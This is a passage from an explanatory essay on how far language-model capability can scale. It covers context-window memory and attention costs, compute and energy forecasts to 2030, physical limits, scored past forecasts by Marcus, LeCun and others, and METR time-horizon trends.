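Recursion also depends on a model that writes reliable code. When Qwen3-Coder replaced GPT-5, the CodeQA score fell from 66 with no calls to other models to 44 with three levels of recursion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which also spoil the results of sub-calls at greater depth. Training on 1,000 examples from a larger model improved the small Qwen3-8B by a median of 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines a stricter design, in which a model working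 on a subproblem sees only that subproblem's text and returns only its answer.

The people running these systems still supply some of the guidance on how to split up a task. The standard instructions include worked examples, and on OOLONG such examples greatly improved the results even when they came from an unrelated task. LongCoT-mini, a test published in 2026 whose problems have many interdependent parts, shows how much explicit hints can matter.

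| GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints on how to split the problem | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive system did far better than GPT-5.2 alone at chess and logic but far worse at mathematics and computer science. With hints, it did better in every subject. So for some kinds of problem, people still had to tell the system how to split up the problem for the method to work.

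### Twenty disks in one window

The 20-disk puzzle shows how a longer window compares with splitting and voting. At ten tokens per move, the full solution takes about 10.5 million tokens, ten times the window of today's leading models. A window of that size could hold the full solution, but for a 95% chance of getting every move right, the model could make only one mistake per 20 million moves. A longer window doesn't reduce mistakes, and the tests of long inputs suggest it would increase them. With separate calls and a lead of three votes, one mistake per 270 moves is good enough, and each call needs only a short prompt.

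A longer window lets a model take in more text at once. The gain in ability is nearly proportional when the task is to find something, smaller when the answer depends on the whole text, and smaller still when it depends on how the parts relate. Splitting a task into steps and voting on the answer to each can let a model complete almost indefinitely long tasks with modest extra computation per step, but only if someone or something knows what the steps are and the model usually gets each one right. When nobody can tell in advance which parts of a text will matter together, as with a contradiction between two distant chapters, the options are to check every pair of passages or have a model read the whole text in one window.

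## How far can size and context be enlarged in practice?

The third sense of "unbounded capability" requires a model that someone can build and pay for. A longer context uses more memory and time on every request, and a bigger model must first be trained, which takes chips, power and money.

### The memory behind a long text

The text in a million-token window takes up only about 2 megabytes, but a model needs far more memory to work with it. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which determines how well the token matches later ones, and a value, which is the information a match passes on. The software stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a standard transformer, this key-value cache takes up the following number of bytes per token:

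2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. There can be fewer key-value heads than attention heads, because several attention heads can share one set of keys and values.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 40 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its predecessor, gives 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number as a common standard. A model with 40 such layers needs a key-value cache of 2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes per token, or 164 gigabytes for a million tokens. That is about 80,000 times the size of the text and more than two Nvidia H100 chips can hold, even without the model's weights. A standard model must also read the whole cache for each token it writes, which takes 49 milliseconds at the memory speed of one H100.

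DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with the text. It merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, shares entries across several layers, and stores most numbers in 4 bits. It also keeps a small, separate cache with full detail on the most recent tokens. A window of ten million tokens would need 8.9 gigabytes for the growing part, so memory alone would not rule it out, although a company serving many users needs a cache for each of them.

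### Comparing every token with every other

Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while the rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the length. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

Epoch AI measured the effect in 2026 by timing how long models took to begin answering prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, the best fit was 1.5 + 20.5x + 11.6x² seconds, where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens. The squared term exceeds the linear one only above about 1.8 million tokens, which is beyond the model's context window. The formula gives 34 seconds at 1 million tokens and 23 minutes at 10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's times showed no sign of a squared term, and a straight-line fit gives just over two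 minutes at 10 million tokens. Both 10-million-token figures are extrapolations far beyond the measurements.

Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde prove in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that computing attention, even approximately, takes time quadratic in the context length unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This unproved hypothesis holds, roughly, that when many short conditions are placed on n yes-or-no variables, no method for finding a setting that satisfies them all is much faster than trying all 2^n settings.

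The formula's n variables can be divided into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. The formula has a solution if a setting of one half can be paired with a setting of the other so that at least one of the two satisfies each condition. There are N² = 2^n pairs, so a method that found a suitable pair in far fewer than N² steps would refute the hypothesis. Attention also compares lists of numbers in pairs, and with the right inputs its output depends on whether a suitable pair exists. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves lower bounds for whole transformers as well as for single attention operations.

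These results concern the worst case and the rate of growth, so large savings are still possible at any particular length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs a search that takes little compute over its compressed entries and attends only to the best matches. The search still covers the whole text, so the work per token grows with length, but only by a quarter between 4,000 and 1 million tokens.

Other designs make different sacrifices:

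| Design | What a new token can attend to | Attention work for n tokens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All earlier tokens | Proportional to n² | Nothing |
| Sliding window | A fixed number of recent tokens | Proportional to n | Direct access to older text |
| Linear attention | A running summary of fixed size | Proportional to n | Details missing from the summary |
| Sparse attention with a full search | The entries that the search selects | Proportional to n², but with a small constant | Anything the search misses |
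| Hybrid, with one full layer in four | Depends on the layer | A quarter of the n² term remains | Full access in most layers |

The open-weight model families Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use the hybrid design, with linear attention in the other layers. Epoch AI infers from its measurements that Anthropic has also moved away from full attention.

*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) identifies tasks on which such savings must reduce accuracy. A standard transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve certain document similarity problems, such as finding the most similar pair in a large collection. Under similar unproved conjectures, no method that takes less than quadratic time can solve them. A model with faster attention could write out the comparisons one by one, but that would also take quadratic time.

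Even linear costs add up when an agent resends the same text with every request. At Claude Opus 5's price for cached text, resending 100,000 tokens in each of 1,000 requests costs $50, and resending 900,000 tokens costs $450. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that if trends continued, a shortage of computing capacity was likely soon, particularly for agents working with long contexts.

### What a bigger model costs

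A widely used rule from 2022 is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs about 120N² operations. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs a hundred times as much computation. The rule is for models that use all their parameters on every token, and many current models do not.

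Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and *AI scaling*. The power figure comes from earlier Epoch AI research reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used in a frontier training run | 5× |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× |
| Power needed for a frontier training run | More than 2× |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | About 3.3× |
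| Total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt of power.

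In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth of five times a year would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading companies kept up that pace, because there are no published figures for the training computation or parameter counts of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

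### The 2024 forecast, two years later

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
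| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit scaling first, followed by chips. That run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

Construction has kept up with this forecast so far. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and today's largest sites draw over 30 times as much. If all of Colossus 2 were used for one nine-month training run at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it would perform about 3 × 10^28 operations. That is already within the range forecast for a single site in 2030, although nobody has announced a run of that size.

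Data is not yet an obvious obstacle either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, a ninth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the tokens available by 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in early 2029. At fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it would get there in late 2029.

Later estimates of the power required are similar to the 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI calculated in 2024. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. In a separate paper, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies would have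 to start building by 2027 for a 2029 training run.

### Limits that could bind by 2031

Money may become a tighter constraint than any of the four. If the capacity of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that annual investment in AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of current annual US GDP.

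The leading AI companies can grow faster than chip production only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of all AI computing capacity in 2025. If their total capacity grew fivefold a year, as their training runs do, while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, rising from about a quarter to all of the world's capacity within two years. They could then devote more of their chips to training, but that would leave fewer for customers.

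Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training computation, but Epoch AI expects that to end soon. Training time has increased 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate runs will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense. If everything else continued at the same pace, training computation would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

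Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) argues that current trends can continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it estimates, repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050. The two forecasts agree fairly closely about the rest of this decade and differ mainly about the years after it.

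### When more chips stop helping

Very large training runs also face a speed limit. Training processes a batch of text, updates the weights and then starts on the next batch. Within a batch, the calculation must pass through the layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. More chips can divide the work in each layer, but they cannot start a layer until the previous one has finished.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate a limit on the size of a three-month training run. They assume a model with 100 layers, each requiring two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips. A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion batches in three months. At 4 million tokens per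 batch, the run could process nearly 9 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. This would take about 2 × 10^31 operations, and under these assumptions no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months.

Efficiency starts to fall long before the absolute limit. As more chips share the work, each does less calculation for every piece of data it exchanges, so it spends more time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, with H100s, this decline starts at about 2 × 10^28 operations per training run. If training runs keep growing on Epoch AI's trend, they would reach that size in late 2027 and the absolute limit in early 2032.

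Both figures are uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The absolute limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times as large would raise it a hundredfold. But beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves the update, and it is unclear how fast that size grows as models improve. Under an optimistic assumption about this growth, runs would remain efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 operations. Cutting delays tenfold would also raise the absolute limit a hundredfold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that current types of hardware can do much better.

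The limit also falls with the square of the number of layers, so adding layers is the most restrictive way to enlarge a model at this scale. Calculating Marcus's repeated SHA1 in one pass would take a network with at least 40,000 layers. With the same batch size and delays, a three-month run for a network that deep could use at most about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, less than a third of what Grok 4 used.

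### Limits that bind only in principle

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. That would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times as many as today's chips perform. Ordinary circuits erase many more intermediate bits, so conventional designs would probably achieve far fewer. The note cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current type of chip can become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as it is now. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

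Forethought also considers how many more chips the available energy could run. AI's share of the world's electricity might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Together these would allow about 300,000 times as much computation with today's chips. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

The amount of information that a finite region can hold is also limited. According to a bound that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, a sphere of radius R metres containing a mass of M kilograms can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R bits. For one kilogram within a radius of ten centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, while the 164-gigabyte cache of a standard model holds about 1.3 × 10^12 bits. The bound implies that any computer of finite size and mass has finitely many states,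 but it is far too high to limit any machine that people know how to build.

### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms can lower the cost of larger models and longer contexts much faster than better chips do. According to DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less cache per token than the company's first language model, from about three years earlier. At the rate Epoch AI gives, chip performance per dollar would have improved only about threefold in that time. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as good at knowledge, reasoning and coding as V4-Pro's, with a third as many parameters and a quarter as many active for each token. These are the company's own tests, and making context cheaper doesn't ensure that a model uses it well.

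Forethought estimates that better software could eventually have the same effect as multiplying computation by about 10^12, but this is its most speculative figure. The estimate starts by comparing a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10^24 operations, with a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes 10^29 to train. OpenAI has not published the real figure for GPT-6 Astra, but 10^29 would be more than three times what Colossus 2 could do in nine months. If the model used less, the gap between its training and human learning is smaller. Most of the rest of the estimate comes from guesses about how far better data and algorithms could improve on human learning.

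Forethought's estimates of the possible gains from software, chips and energy, including all the Sun's output, combine to a factor of about 10^32. For a method that takes 2^n steps, even that gain would add only about 106 to the largest n it can handle, so finding a better method could help more.

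## What should a forecaster conclude about limits?

Jonathan Marcus based several forecasts on his 2023 argument that a language model does a constant amount of work per token, and most of them can now be scored. In *LLMs and computation complexity*, he gave a language model no chance of beating Stockfish, the strongest chess program, because it cannot search deeply enough through the moves. He thought a model could compete with the best human players only if it wrote out its thinking, and even then he considered it unlikely.

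### Chess without search

The Stockfish forecast seems to have held. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652 and reports no language model that plays at competition level by reasoning in words. The forecast covers only models without tools, because an agent with a computer could run Stockfish and copy its moves.

The forecast about models that write only their moves did worse. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind network that plays strong chess without looking ahead. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters and 16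 layers then learned to predict them. To choose a move, the software has the network rate every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's replies.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against human players on Lichess. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorising positions cannot explain the result.

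The chess result only partly tests what Marcus predicted, because the network is not a language model. It reads a chess position and outputs a chance of winning. Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is a language model, was rated 1755.

The network also depended heavily on search done before the games began. Stockfish used 8,864 days of computation to produce the estimates that the network learned to approximate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes this approach as distilling a search algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that a network of fixed size can store a good approximation to the results of search, but not that a model could acquire one from text or surpass the program that trained it. In a tournament between programs, the network finished 412 rating points below the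 version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5 points in 100 games against it.

The Lichess games also involved some search. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, it could make aimless moves instead of finishing the game, so the software checked the position with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice among the five.

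Some of these objections don't apply to Leela Chess Zero's BT4 network. It learned by playing against itself and, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), plays at grandmaster level with a single forward pass per move. But its training games also used tree search. Neither network has been shown to beat the best human, so Marcus's forecast is not strictly refuted. His reason for it is refuted, because a game with too many continuations to search can still have patterns that a fixed amount of computation captures well.

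Enlarging the DeepMind network raised its rating, but each doubling helped less as the network grew. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, or about 60 per doubling, and the next doubling added 40.

### Matrices, code and superhuman ability

Marcus's claim about doing 3×3 matrix arithmetic without written steps is harder to score because the closest later evidence comes from a different kind of arithmetic. Bai and colleagues got a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, which counts against his claim.

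His best forecast was about code. He thought writing code was probably the skill with the greatest potential, though he was unsure whether a model could do it usefully in complex systems. Researchers have since documented steadier progress in coding than in any other area.

His predictions about how models would improve were less accurate. He doubted that written reasoning was an important improvement, and he was pessimistic about AutoGPT, an early program that had a model split a job into subtasks and work through them in a loop. Reasoning models and coding agents now rely on both ideas.

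His broadest forecast was that scaling, prompting and written working would not give language models enough computing power to become superhuman at important problems. He gave no date or measure, so nobody can score it properly. One of his examples was already doubtful. He listed protein folding among tasks that take a lot of computation, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. AlphaFold is a neural network, though not a language model, and it does not simulate the folding.

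In each of these misses, Marcus identified a real limit on one resource but wrongly assumed that a system could not get the same result by using another. The chess networks benefited from search during training, reasoning models get more computation by writing more tokens, and agents run programs.

Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, lists similar mistakes of his own in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). Around 2021, he was fairly certain that predicting the next token could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific task that would change their mind if a model could do it. His list of candidate limits includes finite computational depth, though he notes that chain of thought has already made that one partly wrong.

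### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, quotes a summary of his argument by the commenter Razied. The summary applies the formula that Sinha and colleagues use for steps to single tokens. If each token has probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, so halving the error rate only doubles the length of text the model can get right.

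Razied also gave a reason why errors would lead to more errors. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it reads its own output. Once it has wrongly written that the queen was captured, it continues from a situation that chess books never contain. He tried this with GPT-4, which played sensible, legal moves for about 30 moves and then suggested three illegal ones.

The main rebuttal is that models can correct their own mistakes. A commenter pointed out that they sometimes do this while working through a problem in writing, and end with the right answer. The formula leaves out these corrections. Suppose a correct line of reasoning has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. Without corrections, the chance that it is still right after 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. If the model also has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong line at each step, the chance of being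 right settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the text gets.

Razied replied with the stronger claim that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, a text from the model becomes exponentially less likely to have come from a person as it gets longer. This is correct, but the post's author answered that a text can make sense even if the original writers were unlikely to produce it. Two competent engineers would write different reports on the same bridge, and each would be extremely unlikely to write the other's report.

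Razied thought that teaching models to recover from mistakes would take a collection of their mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet, and he doubted that anyone would ever have one. Reinforcement learning avoided most of this problem by having the model practise on its own text, including its mistakes. As Carlini describes it, DeepSeek had a model attempt hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever led to right answers.

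LeCun's argument describes a real weakness. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning became less accurate after seeing their own errors, while reasoning models did not. But the argument has done badly as a forecast that the whole approach would fail. It also treated a doubling of length as a small gain from halving the error rate, but repeated halvings would make the length grow exponentially.

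### How the optimists did

Forecasters can score only some optimistic claims, such as those that came with dates. The argument that one can always build a bigger model is true whatever happens, so it doesn't help predict what will happen in a particular year.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a task length of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that this length doubled about every seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out about 17 months after o3. The seven-month trend predicted a length of about 10 hours, but METR's November 2026 update put it at about a work week, or 40 hours. The paper had mentioned that the trend might have accelerated, and a four-month doubling time gives 35 hours. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison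 is rough, but extrapolating the faster recent trend worked well.

Bolder forecasts missed. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that included a fast path for AI's ability to write software. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that path predicted that by November 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. The project has since revised its forecasts. Also in 2025, Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* quoted a claim circulating on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. METR's update suggests that this was wrong too, at least for work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

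Forecasts based on scale alone have a mixed record. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's latest language model, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. The large gains around that time came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. People who expected capability to keep rising were right, but model size was only part of the reason.

### Turning a theorem into a forecast

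*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* uses a parable to explain why sceptics so often lose arguments about limits. On another Earth, start-ups sell "Large List Manipulators", which sort a list by inserting each item into its place. A sceptic says they will never sort a million items and is proved wrong, then says the same about a billion. The method can sort a list of any length, but the number of steps grows with the square of the length.

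Insertion sort takes about n²/4 comparisons on average to sort n items. At a billion comparisons a second, it sorts a million items in about four minutes and a billion items in about eight years, while a better method sorts the billion in about 30 seconds. The sceptic in the parable should have forecast how long sorting would take and whether anyone would find the better method.

The same approach works for language models:

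1. Name the task and its size. "Chess" can mean beating a club player or proving whether White can force a win.
2. Decide whether every answer has to be exactly right.
3. Find how fast the work grows with the size, using the best known method.
4. Add the tools and outside memory that a real system would have.
5. Price the result in tokens, energy or money.
6. Compare the price with likely budgets and with measured trends.

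A theorem usually gives only the growth rate, and sometimes only for a model without tools. A forecaster has to get the rest from facts about the task.

Scaling should enable a language model to find contradictions between passages in an archive of 10 million tokens. Suppose a law firm needs this done and can accept missing a few contradictions. The archive doesn't fit in the context window of today's leading models. It contains 10,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, which make about 50 million pairs, and the work of comparing them grows with the square of the archive's length. If software sends the model one pair at a time, the model reads 100 billion tokens in all, which costs $50,000 at 50 cents per million tokens.

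A search index that selects the 50 most closely related passages for each passage would leave only 500,000 pairs to check and cut the cost to $500. It would also reduce false alarms. A model that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would produce about 50,000 false alarms on the full set but about 500 on the smaller one, which is few enough to check again. For an archive ten times as large, checking every pair would cost $5 million, compared with about $5,000 using the index.

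A forecaster can therefore conclude that models can do this task at an affordable price, provided they can recognise a contradiction when they see both passages. It would take an experiment to find out how well they do that. The forecast would change if the firm also wanted to find contradictions that appear only when three passages are read together, because checking all of the roughly 170 billion groups of three would cost about $250 million.

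Scaling should not enable a language model to recover a randomly chosen 256-bit encryption key from messages encrypted with a good modern cipher. The key has to be exactly right, and the best known methods for finding it are not much better than trying every key. The work therefore doubles with each extra bit, and a search for a 256-bit key takes 2^255 attempts on average, or about 6 × 10^76. Giving the model tools doesn't help, because even the fastest known program would have to do the same search.

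Energy alone rules out the search. Each attempt would take many operations, but even at one operation per attempt and the 3 × 10^19 operations per joule that Forethought estimated at Landauer's limit, the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 10^23 years. A quantum computer could in principle reduce the number of steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many.

This forecast is much safer than "AI will never break encryption", because nobody has proved that such ciphers have no shortcut, and a model might help find one. Stealing the key would be a different task that requires different resources.

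Nobody knows the growth rate for most work that people care about, such as running a company or choosing a research project, so a forecaster has to rely on measured trends.

### What the time-horizon chart measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The earlier figures in this table come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the latest from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by *The Information*.

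| Model | Released | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

The measurements become less reliable for the most capable models. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could only place its horizon somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

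Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and used only tasks that a computer can score, which favours those with clear answers. METR acknowledges several differences from real work. Its update included tasks that require judgment, and the results support the critics on this point. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

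Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside the AI companies. On actual research work at OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. At Google, the equivalent figure was about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap to explain.

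### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At about 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.75 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

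This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The index also needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading models once they all get nearly full marks.

### Why a straight line cannot settle the question

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and growth that will eventually level off can look the same for a long time. Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. When the horizon has reached a fraction x of the ceiling, an exponential fitted to the early data is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − x). At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 11% too high.

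METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, which is too wide for anyone to detect an 11% difference. If the current horizon is 40 hours, the chart is equally compatible with a ceiling at 400 hours, or ten weeks of work, and with no ceiling.

A flattened line would not prove a bound either. Models might have run out of measurable tasks, or companies might have stopped increasing their spending. Carlini gives the space programme as an example. NASA's budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then its share of government spending fell by half within another five. No physical law prevented a base on the Moon, but anyone who extended the line from the 1960s would have been badly wrong.

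### Does steady progress need exponentially rising spending?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that charts of AI progress obscure how much computation the progress takes. According to a 2020 scaling law from OpenAI researchers, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as the twentieth root of the computation used to train it. Halving the error therefore takes about a million times (2^20) as much computation. Steady improvement on such a chart requires multiplying the computation at every step.

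Ord extends the argument to the computation models use when they answer. A company pays for training once, but long written reasoning adds a cost every time a model does a task. Time-horizon charts usually leave this cost out, so part of the apparent progress may come from spending more on each attempt.

Two considerations weaken this conclusion. First, prediction error is a poor measure of ability, because a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. Second, better methods lower the cost of a given level of ability, as DeepSeek's cheaper models show. Neither refutes Ord's point about the most capable models, which have kept using more computation.

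METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that figure very uncertain.

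The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree, and Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

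Even if METR is right, its finding does not contradict Ord's. METR says training computation did not start growing faster, but it was already growing exponentially. Progress can accelerate for another reason and still depend on exponentially rising spending.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027 because spending on reinforcement learning will no longer be able to grow much faster than total spending. It could do so at first because it started from a small share of the budget. If it started at 1% and grew tenfold a year while the total stayed the same, it would take up the whole budget after two years. From then on it could grow only as fast as the budget.

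### Fast and slow forecasters

| Forecaster | Expectation | Main reason | Does it rely on a computational limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* | AI that improves itself without people may be less than a year away, on a simple extrapolation | METR's study of Anthropic | No |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Human-level general AI in about three years (median) | Tenfold yearly growth in time horizons, with a later slowdown | No; the slowdown comes from spending |
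| Carlini | Human-level AI within three years and a five-year plateau are both possible | Earlier supposed limits failed, but growth rarely continues for ever | He expects some fundamental obstacle but cannot name it |
| Naam | Much slower progress on real work than the charts suggest | Data from OpenAI and Google | No |
| Jonathan Marcus (2023) | Superhuman language models are unlikely | Constant work per token | Yes |

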